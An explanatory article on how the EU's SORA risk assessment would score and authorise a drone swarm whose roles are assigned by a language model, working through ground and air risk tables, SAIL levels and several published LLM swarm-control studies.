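# Whether EASA's SORA risk assessment can approve a drone swarm controlled by a language model

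## What SORA decides, and who approves what

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, is a ten-step method for assessing how dangerous a planned drone operation is and how much proof of safety its operator must supply. Operators in the European Union use it for flights that go beyond the everyday rules for small drones but do not need the full certification required for airliners. An international group of aviation authorities wrote SORA, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, in September 2025. National aviation authorities use it when deciding on applications.

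Suppose a company sends eight small drones beyond the pilot's sight, over a few square kilometres of farmland, to look for fawns in the grass before mowing. Six search the fields with thermal cameras, one relays radio traffic, and one leads the group to the next strip. A program built around a large language model reads their reports and assigns new roles during the search. For example, the relay starts searching, a searcher with a weak battery takes over as relay nearer home, and a follower becomes the leader. Nobody wrote down these switches beforehand, and nobody could list all the ones that might occur. But SORA begins with a written description of the operation, which raises the question of whether an authority can use it to approve this flight.

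A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a written request by predicting the reply one piece at a time. Engineers can describe each drone's position, battery level and task in words and ask the model which drone should do what. The model's answers are computed from billions of numerical settings fixed in training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote and an inspector could read.

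### Where SORA stands in law

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories. In the open category an operator needs no permission and files no declaration, but has to stay within tight limits, one of which is normally keeping the drone in sight. At the other end is the certified category, for carrying people, for dangerous goods that could put bystanders at high risk in an accident, and for anything else an authority thinks too risky without certification. There the drone and its operator both need certificates, and the pilot may need a licence. The specific category lies in between. An operator in it generally needs an operational authorisation from the national authority, although for some standard types of flight a declaration is enough. The fawn search belongs here, if only because the drones fly out of sight. (Had the police or a rescue service run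 the search, EU law would mostly have left it to national rules.)

Article 11 of the regulation requires the operator to assess the risk, and SORA is one accepted way to do so. It is an "acceptable means of compliance", which EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) defines as a non-binding standard that people and organisations use to show that they comply with the law. The same decision keeps the older SORA 2.0 in force alongside the new version. EASA's *AMC & GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023) also explicitly allows operators to use a different method. The swarm company could therefore use its own, but it would have to persuade its authority that the method does the same job, which is unlikely to be easier than using SORA.

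The scope of SORA 2.5, as published in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), covers "one or multiple" drones of any class and size, so it does not exclude swarms. Where several drones fly in relation to one another, as in a light show, EASA recommends that the operator look at common-mode failures (one cause that makes several drones fail together) and adapt SORA "as needed" in consultation with the authority. It gives very little instruction on how to adapt it. EASA also warns readers not to treat the method as a checklist or expect it to answer every problem an operation might raise.

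### An authorisation is not a certificate

An operator who completes the SORA process successfully receives an operational authorisation, which permits that operator to make a series of flights within stated limits. SORA does not certify anything. A certificate is a finding about an aircraft's design, and a different body issues it. Under EU law, the national authority judges the operation and the crew's competence, while EASA is the authority for the design of the drone and its components.

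How far EASA is involved depends on the operation's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), a grade from I to VI that combines the danger to people on the ground with the danger to crewed aircraft. EASA sets out the division as follows.

| SAIL | Proof that the design complies | Who issues that proof | Who authorises the flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, II and III | Statement of compliance, which the national authority may accept | The designer of the drone or component | National authority |
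| IV | Design verification report | EASA | National authority |
| V and VI | Type certificate | EASA | National authority |

The one exception is when the operator claims the highest grade of reliability for the system that keeps the drone inside its area, or for a device that softens an impact, such as a parachute. The authority should then ask for an EASA design verification report on that feature, regardless of the SAIL.

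EASA originally intended the design verification report for both SAIL III and SAIL IV. A designer working at SAIL III can now instead follow EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*, a published set of ways to meet the design requirements, and declare on the accompanying forms that the drone meets those requirements.

*BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization* (sUAS News, 2026) reports an announcement by CATUAV, a Catalan operator, that it had obtained Spain's first SAIL III authorisation, for drone deliveries in urban areas beyond the pilot's sight. RigiTech, which makes the Eiger 3 drone, supplied the technical basis. AESA, the Spanish authority, applied EASA's new means of compliance together with SORA 2.5. The work took nearly a year. This early case shows who does what: the manufacturer took responsibility for the drone, the operator applied for authorisation,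 and the national authority granted it. However, a delivery service flying one type of aircraft is not a precedent for a swarm controlled by a language model.

EU law defines an unmanned aircraft system as the aircraft plus the equipment for controlling it remotely, so a language model that directs eight drones looks like part of the system's design even if it runs on a laptop. At SAIL III or below, EASA would not have to examine it, and the national authority may take the designer's word. The designer could well be the applicant. EASA allows for an operator installing a component on somebody else's drone, and lets an authority accept a statement from the designer of a component as well as from the designer of the whole system. A company that bought eight ordinary drones and wrote its own swarm controller might therefore vouch for its own controller. EASA's example of a component is a parachute,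 and it is less clear whether an authority would accept a language model as a component. The authority is also free to refuse, since the text says only that it "may" accept the statement.

### The 2026 proposals

EASA is also preparing to change the underlying regulations, including those for the specific category. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, described a draft, NPA 2026-103, that EASA circulated to industry in June 2026. The draft would loosen the rules for professional operators while tightening them for hobbyists, with mandatory training and registration starting at 100 grams instead of 250. It would let more professional operations at around SAIL II go ahead on a declaration, under "standard scenarios" that fix the conditions beforehand. It would also move part of the safety assessment from operators to manufacturers, so an operator might not need a full SORA if the drone and the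 way of using it have already passed an assessment against set standards.

The motive is to reduce workload. About 70% of authorised operations in the specific category are flights in urban areas within the pilot's sight, at SAIL I or II, according to EASA figures in Unmanned Airspace's *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations*. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* reports an EASA survey of 11 member states, in which 496 of 2,486 active authorisations, or one in five, were for flights beyond the pilot's sight. An addendum to the June draft would make such flights easier by letting states set up a reduced version of U-space, the EU's system of traffic services for drones.

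Fred (2026) reported in *Réglementation européenne* that EASA published proposals on 18 September 2026 to amend the two founding drone regulations. The proposals will not affect the fawn search soon, because on the timetable DroneXL gave in June, the first changes could take effect from mid-2028 and the full framework not before 2031. The measures DroneXL listed for the specific category do not cover swarms or AI controllers. A standard scenario would probably suit the company badly anyway, because it avoids an individual assessment by fixing in advance what the operation will look like.

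### How safe the operation has to be

Behind the grades and forms are a few numbers. EASA sets a target level of safety for people who are not taking part in the operation:

- on the ground, fewer than one death per million flight hours (10⁻⁶ per hour);
- in the air, fewer than one mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) where pilots mostly keep themselves apart by looking out;
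- in the air, fewer than one such collision per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

EASA chose these values so that drones would put bystanders at no greater risk than crewed aviation does. The values are so strict that no operator will prove it meets them by flying and recording deaths, since a single drone flying day and night would need about 114 years to build up a million hours.

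SORA applies the target indirectly, by separating how often an operation goes out of control from how much harm follows when it does. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one crash in a thousand over empty farmland killed somebody, the operator could lose control once in a thousand flight hours and just meet the limit of one death per million hours. Over a town, where perhaps one crash in ten would kill somebody, the operator could lose control only once in 100,000 hours. A higher SAIL means a lower tolerable rate of losing control and stricter requirements for design, crew and procedures.

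SORA's risk calculation does not yet include collisions between drones, though EASA expects anyone flying several at once to have a plan for keeping them apart. It also excludes privacy and security, so an authority worried about someone hacking the swarm has to raise that separately.

The operator then has to show that each safety measure works. EASA grades the measure on integrity, meaning how well it reduces the risk, and on assurance, meaning how certain anyone can be from the evidence that it does. Each grade can be low, medium or high. The combined grade, called robustness, is the lower of the two, so a measure with high integrity but low assurance has low robustness.

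For low assurance, the operator declares that the measure is good enough, and the authority may ask for evidence later. For medium assurance, the operator also submits the evidence, unless it has followed a means of compliance that EASA has published. For high assurance, the authority, or a body it designates, checks that the measure is good enough. If the fawn company only declares that its crew can halt all eight drones within three seconds of a bad order from the model, the authority can credit the measure at no more than low robustness, even if the claim is true.

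### Volumes, and what it means to lose control

SORA also has set terms for the spaces where a drone may be. The innermost space is the flight geography, where the drone flies during normal operation. The operator can define it as a corridor along each planned route, or as one larger volume that holds many similar flights with changing paths. The larger volume is useful for a swarm because the company can draw it over the fields without predicting which drone will be in which part.

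The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. A drone that strays into it is always in an abnormal situation, and somebody has to bring it back or land it safely. The two volumes together make up the operational volume. The ground risk buffer is a margin on the ground around the operational volume's footprint, where a drone that has left the volume should come down. The adjacent ground area and the adjacent airspace lie beyond the buffer, and a runaway drone could plausibly end up there. Containment is SORA's term for the technical and procedural measures that keep a drone within the operational volume and the buffer, and so out of these adjacent areas.

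An operation is then in one of two states. Under EASA's definition, it is in control when the remote crew can manage the current situation so that nobody on the ground or aboard a crewed aircraft is in immediate danger. This includes abnormal situations, such as a partial equipment failure, for which the crew has a contingency procedure. The other state is loss of control, in which the outcome "highly relies on providence" or no contingency procedure can handle the situation. A drone enters this state when it leaves the operational volume, departs from its route and crashes because the pilot cannot control it, or goes through an unplanned flight termination (an emergency end to the flight, for instance by cutting the motors), even if it drops harmlessly into the middle of the field.

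The same distinction applies to the model's decisions. If the model makes two drones leader at once and the search stalls, the crew can order every drone to hover and fix the problem, so the operation is still in control. If it sends a searcher over the road and out of the operational volume, control is lost. If the crew can no longer tell what the drones are doing and shuts them down in the air, the shutdown limits the damage, but the event still counts as a loss of control, even though every drone stayed where it was supposed to be.

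Under these definitions, whether a role switch is a loss of control depends on whether the crew can manage what follows, not on whether anyone foresaw it. This helps the company, which cannot list the switches, but it also relies heavily on the crew in the van. EASA accepts elsewhere in the same document that a highly automated drone may fly with no possibility for a pilot to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of control that depends on the remote crew. An applicant whose crew mostly watches while a language model gives the orders would have to agree with the authority on what "manage" means.

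## How SORA scores ground risk and air risk

Once the company and its authority agree on what counts as losing control, they use Steps 2 to 7 of SORA to settle how often it may happen. Steps 2 and 3 give the operation a ground risk class (GRC), a numerical score for the danger to people below. Steps 4 and 5 give it an air risk class (ARC), a letter from a to d for how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft. Step 6 sets requirements for avoiding those aircraft, and Step 7 combines the GRC and ARC into the SAIL.

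### The model behind the ground score

The ground score comes from a short multiplication. *Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) uses the same general form: the probability that an aircraft fails, times the number of people in the crash zone, times the chance that they die. SORA's version appears in its Annex F, by JARUS, the international group of aviation authorities that wrote SORA. In words, it is:

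deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × critical area × people per unit of area × chance of death

The critical area is the ground where a crashing drone would hit anyone present. EASA describes it as the area where a person is expected to die, so the chance of death is set at one. This is cautious for a small drone, which will sometimes only injure the person it hits. The scheduling paper instead calculates the chance of death from the impact energy and the shelter that trees and buildings provide. SORA accounts for shelter later, as a credit.

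EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives the formula. The drone comes down at an angle of 35 degrees towards a person 1.8 metres tall, so it could hit that person anywhere along the last 2.6 metres of its path (1.8 divided by the tangent of 35 degrees). For a drone up to 1 metre across, the critical area is

A = 2 × r × 2.6 + ½ × π × r²

where r is half the drone's width plus 0.3 metres for the person's own radius. A drone exactly 1 metre across has an r of 0.8 metres and a critical area of about 5.1 square metres. EASA uses a rounder and slightly larger figure, 6.5 square metres, for every drone in this size class. Larger drones can also slide along the ground after impact, and the figure grows tenfold with each size class: 65 square metres for drones up to 3 metres, 650 for those up to 8 metres, and so on.

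To apply the formula to the fawn search, assume that 50 people live on each square kilometre of the farmland. An area of 6.5 square metres then contains 0.000325 people on average, so about one crash in 3,000 would kill somebody. To stay within one death per million flight hours, a drone could lose control at most about once in 325 hours. Over a city with 50,000 people per square kilometre, about one crash in three would kill somebody, and the same drone could lose control only once in 325,000 hours.

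The rate of losing control covers every cause. In a comment on EASA's guidelines, published by EASA, S. Pizziol pointed out that Annex F counts bad operating conditions and human error, even when someone flies a working aircraft into the ground. A crash caused by a bad order from the language model would presumably count too, though the formula has no separate term for it.

### Reading the score off the table

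EASA publishes the results of this arithmetic as a table, so an operator doesn't have to do it. Each cell gives the intrinsic ground risk class, which is the score before any credits.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
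| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

Apart from the row for controlled ground, each step down the table means ten times as many people, and each step to the right means ten times as much critical area. Either step adds one point. The score is therefore logarithmic, like the scale for earthquakes, and one more point means that a crash is about ten times as likely to kill somebody. (A controlled ground area is one where only people involved in the operation are present, and the operator is responsible for keeping everyone else out.)

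The drone has to fit a column on both size and speed. The speed is the highest airspeed that can be commanded, as the designer defines it, rather than the speed planned for the flight. A drone 60 centimetres across that can reach 28 metres per second belongs in the second column, even if the company promises to fly it at walking pace. EASA's reason is that a drone out of control may fly faster than planned.

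An operator who thinks the column overstates the risk can calculate the critical area instead. In an example from EASA's guidelines, a drone 3.4 metres across belongs in the 8-metre column by size, but its calculated critical area is 62 square metres. The operator may therefore use the 3-metre column, which lowers the ground risk score by one point. An alternative formula covers helicopters and multirotors that fall at an angle steeper than 60 degrees. Neither method helps the fawn company if its drones are already in the smallest column.

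The operator uses the highest population density anywhere in the operational volume and the ground risk buffer, however briefly a drone would be there. The consultancy Egis discusses this rule in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*. Operators used to average the density along the route, but Annex F treats averaging as better suited to crewed aviation, where the people most at risk are the passengers, who are exposed for the whole flight. People on the ground are exposed only while the drone is near, and an average would hide the risk to those living under the most densely populated part of the route.

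A single farmhouse can raise the ground risk score even in open country. For flights below about 150 metres, EASA suggests maps with cells of 200 by 200 metres, or 0.04 square kilometres. A family of four living in one cell gives it a density of 100 people per square kilometre, which raises the score from 3 to 4. If the authority has no suitable map, the operator may use verbal descriptions instead. EASA describes areas with under 50 people per square kilometre as "areas of small farms", so the same fields could score 3 by description and 4 by map. The company could also redraw its volume so that both the volume and the buffer miss the house.

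Population maps can also be inaccurate because people move around. According to EASA, the maps on its platform currently give one density for each area, and later releases may show how it changes over time. An operator who finds a mistake in the official map can offer better data, such as satellite images or a site inspection. Operators must wait until Step 3 to argue that fewer people are present at the hour of the flight.

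### Credits for reducing the ground risk

In the optional Step 3, the operator can subtract points for measures that make a crash less likely to kill somebody. EASA recognises four types of measure, and the number of points each one subtracts depends on its robustness.

| Measure | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1(A): sheltering, because most people below are inside buildings | −1 | −2 | Not available |
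| M1(B): operational restrictions, such as flying when fewer people are about | None | −1 | −2 |
| M1(C): watching the ground during the flight | −1 | Not available | Not available |
| M2: softening the impact, for instance with a parachute | None | −1 | −2 |

Each point represents a factor of ten, so a one-point credit should correspond to cutting the risk by about 90%. For sheltering, that would mean roughly nine in ten people are under a roof that the drone could not break through. EASA wants operators to check their claims against this figure. The M1 measures together cannot bring the score below the lowest value in its column, because no area can have fewer bystanders than a controlled ground area. If the final score is still above 7, the operation is outside SORA, and the operator has to change the operation or turn to the certified category.

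Claiming a credit can also change the result of an earlier step. A parachute changes how a drone comes down, so the operator must recheck whether the ground risk buffer is large enough. A larger buffer may include a village, which would raise the intrinsic score and counteract the parachute's credit.

None of these four measures involves better decisions by the drone. M1(C) comes closest because it applies during the flight, but it concerns noticing and avoiding people on the ground. A company couldn't claim a point for a language model that assigns roles unusually well. EASA lets authorities accept additional measures with their own credits, so an applicant could try to get credit for the model that way, but the applicant would have to argue that the model reduces the harm from a crash and not merely the number of crashes.

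The previous version, SORA 2.0, scores some of this differently. Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, still explains the old tables on its website. Those tables have only one row for flights beyond the pilot's sight over a populated area, so a small drone scores 5 over both a suburb and a city centre. They also subtract up to four points for M1 and add a point if the operator has no adequate emergency response plan. The change record in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) shows that the working group rebuilt the ground table from Annex F, dropped the emergency plan as a mitigation, and moved the benefit of keeping a drone in sight from the table to the credits. An operator who uses the wrong version can easily get a score that is off by a point.

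### The airspace decision tree

JARUS's *Anexo C Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigacion estrategica* (2024) describes the air risk class as a general, qualitative grade, with no formula like the one for ground risk. Only crewed aircraft count toward it, so eight drones crossing each other's paths do not change the class.

If the authority or the air traffic service has published a map of collision risk, the operator uses it. Otherwise the operator follows a decision tree, which sorts airspace into 12 categories according to its height, whether air traffic control manages it, whether an airport or heliport is nearby, and whether the land below is urban or rural. The branches that matter for small drones give the following results.

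| Where the drone flies | Initial ARC |
|---|---|
| Airspace where crewed aircraft are not expected, such as a reserved zone | a |
| Below 500 feet (about 150 m), uncontrolled, over rural land | b |
| Below 500 feet, uncontrolled, over urban land | c |
| Below 500 feet, in controlled airspace or where transponders are mandatory | c |
| Above 500 feet, uncontrolled | c |
| Above 500 feet, in controlled airspace or where transponders are mandatory | d |
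| Near an airport or heliport | c or d, depending on the class of airspace |

EASA calls the first kind of airspace atypical. It includes reserved zones and can include very low airspace close to obstacles, where crewed aircraft generally don't fly. The early glossary in JARUS's *Annex I* (2024) defines "near" an airport using distances such as 5 nautical miles from an airport with a working control tower and 2 nautical miles from a heliport with a published instrument procedure.

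"Rural" has a narrower meaning in the decision tree than in everyday speech. EASA defines it as land outside any populated area and outside an aerodrome's traffic zone. A populated area is any part of a city, town or settlement in substantial residential, commercial or recreational use. A suburb of detached houses with gardens is not rural, so a drone flying over it at 100 metres in uncontrolled airspace starts at ARC-c rather than ARC-b.

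The operator has to assess the whole operational volume, which may cross several kinds of airspace. The authority can raise the air risk class if local conditions make the decision tree's result too low, for instance during an event that attracts helicopters.

### Lowering the air risk, and avoiding what remains

In Step 5, the operator can argue for a lower air risk class by using strategic mitigations, which are measures arranged before the flight. Some are the operator's own restrictions, such as flying in a smaller area or only at certain hours. Others come from airspace rules set by an authority.

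EASA also lowers the air risk class by one for operators who keep their drones in sight or use airspace observers, who scan the sky and tell the pilot about other aircraft. Every drone has to stay within visual range of the pilot or an observer. EASA assumes that an observer can't spot an aircraft more than 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) away, and a warning should take less than 15 seconds to reach the pilot. The reduction can lower the class from c to b, but never from b to a.

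A few observers at the edges of the fields might be enough for the fawn company. But the company would have to draw the operational volume so that every part of it is within range of an observer, because it can't know beforehand which drone the language model will send to a far corner.

The remaining air risk class sets the tactical mitigation performance requirement, which is how well the operation must detect and avoid other aircraft during flight. ARC-a carries no requirement, ARC-b a low one, ARC-c a medium one and ARC-d a high one. Operators who keep the drones in sight or use observers do not have to meet these requirements, but they need a written scheme for spotting traffic and deciding when to give way.

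According to Traficom, an operator at the low level has to detect at least half of all aircraft in the surrounding airspace. Web-based tracking services, cheap receivers for the position signals that aircraft transmit, and listening to aviation radio are all acceptable. The usual response below 500 feet is to descend quickly to a height where no crewed aircraft would be. At the medium level, EASA expects equipment closer to what aviation already uses.

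The tactical requirements cover five functions: detect, decide, command, execute, and a feedback loop to check the result. They are the only part of Steps 2 to 7 where the company has to show how the system makes a decision. But that decision is about how to respond to a passing helicopter, and the air risk class sets the requirement without being affected by it. The language model need not be involved if the pilot sends the order to descend directly to all eight drones. If the order passes through the model, the company will have to show that the model forwards it reliably and in time.

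### From two scores to one SAIL

Step 7 is another table.

| Air risk class | GRC 2 or lower | GRC 3 | GRC 4 | GRC 5 | GRC 6 | GRC 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The table takes the higher of two minimum SAILs, one set by ground risk and the other by air risk. The ground score (GRC) sets a minimum one below itself, so a GRC of 4 means at least SAIL III. For air risk, ARC-a, b, c and d set minimums of SAIL I, II, IV and VI. Reducing one risk therefore doesn't lower the SAIL unless that risk alone sets the higher minimum. If the fawn company had a strip of airspace reserved for its search, it would move from ARC-b to ARC-a and no longer need to detect aircraft, but its GRC of 3 would keep it at SAIL II.

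Each level corresponds to a rate of losing control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, from the document register of Transpordiamet, the Estonian transport authority, gives this rate as 10^-SAIL per flight hour. At SAIL II, that is less than once in 100 hours. EASA gives matching figures for the higher levels: once in 10,000 hours at SAIL IV, once in 100,000 at SAIL V and once in a million at SAIL VI. EASA also says that the SAIL is not quantitative, since an operator has to deliver a set of evidence. Together, that evidence should support the rate for the level.

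These rates do not always meet the target of one death per million hours. At SAIL II, over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, one loss of control in 100 hours and one death in about 3,000 crashes give roughly three deaths per million hours. The rate meets the target at about 15 people per square kilometre, in the middle of the band from 5 to 50. JARUS allows for part of this gap. Its program for the Annex F calculations, *CasEx* (2023), subtracts 0.3 from every score by default, which halves the risk on this scale. It calls this "conservative compensation", presumably because other assumptions in the model are pessimistic. A factor of two or three is not alarming in a table that works in steps of ten, but the SAIL is not a precise measure of safety.

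### The same drones at four sites

Suppose the company flies its eight drones in four places. Each drone is under 1 metre across and cannot exceed 25 metres per second. They fly beyond the pilot's sight and below 500 feet. Except at the range, they fly in ordinary uncontrolled airspace away from airports. The results below are SORA's scores for each drone.

| Site | Ground risk class | Air risk class | SAIL | Tolerable loss of control |
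|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed range in reserved airspace | 1 | a | I | Once in 10 hours |
| Farmland, under 50 people per km² | 3 | b | II | Once in 100 hours |
| Suburb, under 5,000 people per km², with observers | 5, less 1 for sheltering | c, lowered to b | III | Once in 1,000 hours |
| Suburb, without observers | 5, less 1 for sheltering | c | IV | Once in 10,000 hours |
| City, under 50,000 people per km² | 6, less 1 for sheltering | c | IV | Once in 10,000 hours |
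| City, without the sheltering credit | 6 | c | V | Once in 100,000 hours |

Drones on the closed range stay below SAIL II only because both ground risk and air risk are low. If the company kept bystanders out but flew in ordinary rural airspace, the drones would be at ARC-b and SAIL II, the same as on the farm.

In the suburb, the company needs both the sheltering credit and observers to reach SAIL III. With the credit alone, the ground score falls from 5 to 4, but the air risk stays at ARC-c, which keeps the operation at SAIL IV. With observers alone, the ground score of 5 keeps it there. Reaching SAIL III spares the company an EASA design verification report, a large saving in return for posting a few observers with binoculars and radios.

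Over the city, the sheltering credit lowers the SAIL to IV, and without it the company would need a type certificate. Observers alone don't lower it further, because a ground score of 5 keeps it at IV. To reach SAIL III, the company would have to use observers and also cut the ground score by another point, perhaps with parachutes of medium robustness. Many cities have an airport close by, and if the flight counts as near that airport and the decision tree gives ARC-d, the operation is at SAIL VI, no matter how many people are indoors.

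### Where the controller comes in

To get these scores, the company has to supply the size and top speed of its drones, the number of people below, the kind of airspace, and any measures it claims credit for. It doesn't have to describe what decides where the drones go, and the underlying calculation doesn't use that information either. In JARUS's *Source code for casex.annex_f_tables*, the function that returns the ground score takes the population density, the critical area, the drone's width and a switch for the 0.3 compensation. If the company replaced its language model with a fixed flight plan or eight human pilots, every number in the table of sites would stay the same.

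This is reasonable because a falling drone does the same harm whatever made it fall. The quality of the controller mainly affects how often control is lost, which SORA addresses later through the evidence it requires. The scores also assume the worst place in the volume and the drone's maximum speed, so a drone that switches from relaying to searching mid-flight cannot worsen them as long as it stays inside the volume.

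The separation isn't perfect, however. Multiplying the critical area by the average density only works if where a drone comes down is unrelated to where people are. The fawn search may break that assumption, because its drones look for warm bodies in the grass, which could include dog walkers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller mistakes people for fawns so often that a drone spends 1% of its time directly above someone. If the drone lost power at a random moment, the chance of hitting a person would be about 30 times the chance calculated from the map's average density for farmland with 50 people per square kilometre. A careless human pilot could make the same mistake, but the ground score doesn't account for bad decisions that increase the harm from each crash in this way.

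Otherwise the controller matters only when the company has to produce the evidence its SAIL requires. EASA lists 17 operational safety objectives, and the SAIL determines how robustly an operator must meet each one. Objective 5 concerns whether the system's design takes account of safety and reliability, so it is an obvious place to examine a language model that gives orders to drones. The required robustness is low at SAIL III, medium at SAIL IV and high at SAIL V. At SAILs I and II the operator normally doesn't have to show the authority that it meets this objective, although EASA encourages it to consider the objective and has further guidance for novel or complex designs at SAIL II. The fawn search is at SAIL II because few people live near the fields, so its authority may see very little evidence about the model.

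## How language models assign roles in a swarm, and why their choices cannot be listed in advance

An authority asking the fawn company about its controller would first need to know which decisions the language model makes. In published systems, the model may assign roles, choose only a destination for each drone, or call the drones' flight functions one at a time. In RALLY, one of the better documented systems, drones change roles in flight, but the language model doesn't choose the roles.

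### How RALLY makes a decision

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RALLY*, simulated eight drones that have to cover target areas while a hostile drone chases them. The drones score only when at least three of them gather at a target, but the pursuer heads for the nearest group of three or more, so they have to keep grouping and scattering. Each drone runs its own copy of a small language model and exchanges messages only with drones close by. A decision takes five steps:

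1. Software writes the drone's observations into a fixed text template. These include its own position, the teammates in range, the points that currently score, and the pursuer's position and velocity.
2. The language model receives this text, along with a description of the task and some advice on how to reason, and proposes one of eight possible destinations.
3. A separate neural network picks the drone's role, which is Commander, Coordinator or Executor.
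4. The drone exchanges its role and proposed destination with its neighbours.
5. Software writes all of this into a second prompt, and the language model outputs the final destination.

A second neural network, trained beforehand, then steers the drone there, avoiding obstacles and keeping the formation, and a conventional flight controller handles the motors.

A Commander chooses the destination that is best for itself. A Coordinator weighs its own gain against the team's and gives priority to the Commander's choice. An Executor normally follows the Coordinator. The role is a word in the second prompt, and it affects the drone's movement indirectly, by influencing how the language model weighs the neighbours' proposals.

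The first prompt asks the language model to suggest a role, but the network's choice replaces that suggestion. For each role k, the network estimates a value Q(o, k), which is how good the outcome should be if a drone with observations o takes that role. It then picks the role with the highest value. Wang and colleagues trained the network on recorded roles that GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, had suggested in simulated missions, then let it improve on them by trial and error.

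During training, another network combined the eight drones' values into one value for the team. Raising any one drone's value could never lower the team's (∂Q_team/∂Q_i ≥ 0). This lets each drone pick its own best role without consulting the others, but it is less suitable when a role's value depends on what the other drones choose. In the fawn search, for example, one radio relay may be essential and a second one a waste. In RALLY, a drone picks its role before it receives its neighbours' roles, and duplicates occur. In one example in the paper's appendix, a drone and one of its neighbours are both Coordinators.

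An authority assessing RALLY would therefore have several trained components to ask about. The one that picks roles is much simpler than a language model, since it takes a short list of numbers and can return only one of three roles.

### What the RALLY tests measured

Each test mission lasted 1,000 simulation steps, with a new decision every 50 steps. Over 30 missions, RALLY had the highest average reward and the smallest spread among four controllers. Two of the other three controllers used a language model, and one did not.

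Wang and colleagues also varied the number of roles. With only Executors, the average reward was about −3,000. Rewards are mostly negative because collisions and interference by the pursuer carry heavy penalties. Adding Commanders raised the average slightly but made results vary much more from mission to mission. Three roles gave the best combination of high reward and low spread. Adding a fourth role, a Decoy to distract the pursuer, lowered the reward and increased the spread. A company that wants a short list of roles for safety may therefore not have to give up any performance.

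The paper also contains a proof that two prompts work better than one. But the proof assumes that the extra reasoning improves decisions, which is most of the conclusion, so the test missions are better evidence.

The language model sometimes gave answers that the software couldn't use, such as "region 8" instead of a pair of coordinates. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on 8,231 filtered examples from GPT-4o and added fixed fallback rules. If the model's second answer is also unusable, a Commander keeps its original destination, a Coordinator follows a valid Commander if there is one, and an Executor follows a valid Commander or Coordinator.

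Speed is a bigger problem. The small models took 14 to 18 seconds on average to produce an answer on a powerful desktop graphics card. A fawn-search drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 140 to 180 metres in that time, so its new orders would be based on out-of-date information. All of RALLY's tests were simulations, including a more realistic set with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, so none showed how this delay would affect drones flying outdoors.

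### Systems that give the model other powers

The fawn company's language model assigns the roles itself. *AeroWeaver* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to this. When it sets up a task, a language model called the Commander (here a program, rather than a role for a drone) reads the mission and gives each drone a role and a goal. Each drone has its own language-model agent, which picks from a menu of ready-made skills. Messages from nearby drones are added to the agent's next prompt. If the agent makes an invalid choice, the drone holds its position. Lou and colleagues tested AeroWeaver only in simulation. They also mention AERIS, a related system that moves role-specific language modules from one drone to another during flight.

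In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025), the language model chooses the chain of command for the whole swarm. Under centralised control, every drone communicates directly with a control centre. Under hierarchical control, lead drones pass orders on to the others. Under "holonic" control, drones form teams by communicating with their neighbours. The model switches between these as batteries run down or radio links worsen, and it informs the human operator.

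In their simulation, the swarm that could switch was connected from the start and grew to 126 drones. A swarm under permanent centralised control never grew beyond 20, because the energy each drone uses for communication rises with the size of the swarm. These results follow from fixed formulas for the energy each drone uses per round, which in a swarm of N drones is 10 + 5N units under centralised control, 10 + 3√N under hierarchical control and 11 under holonic control. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of switching if the model chooses well, but doesn't measure how often it chooses badly.

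A bad choice could leave drones unable to communicate. Sadik and colleagues assume that hierarchical control needs at least 14 drones and holonic control at least 42, and that drones in a swarm below the minimum can't communicate at all. Yet their table of recommendations includes hierarchical control for a small swarm mapping a large area. If eight drones count as small, a model following the table would cut the fawn company's drones off from one another, at least in the study's simulation, which involved no real flights.

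*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with the most freedom. A user describes the mission in ordinary language, and the language model carries it out by calling functions on each drone, such as "take off", "go to" and "land". The model receives the result of each call before it chooses the next one. Surrounding software rejects badly formed commands, such as a take-off to a negative height, and adds a reminder to the prompt if the model tries to finish while drones are still in the air. The possible outcomes cannot be listed in advance because "go to" accepts coordinates. These drones, too, flew only in simulation.

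In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) used the same function-calling approach for single drones. They scored 27 real flights, of which 25 passed. The drones were small quadcopters flown in an outdoor cage about 6 metres across, with nets to catch them and a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors.

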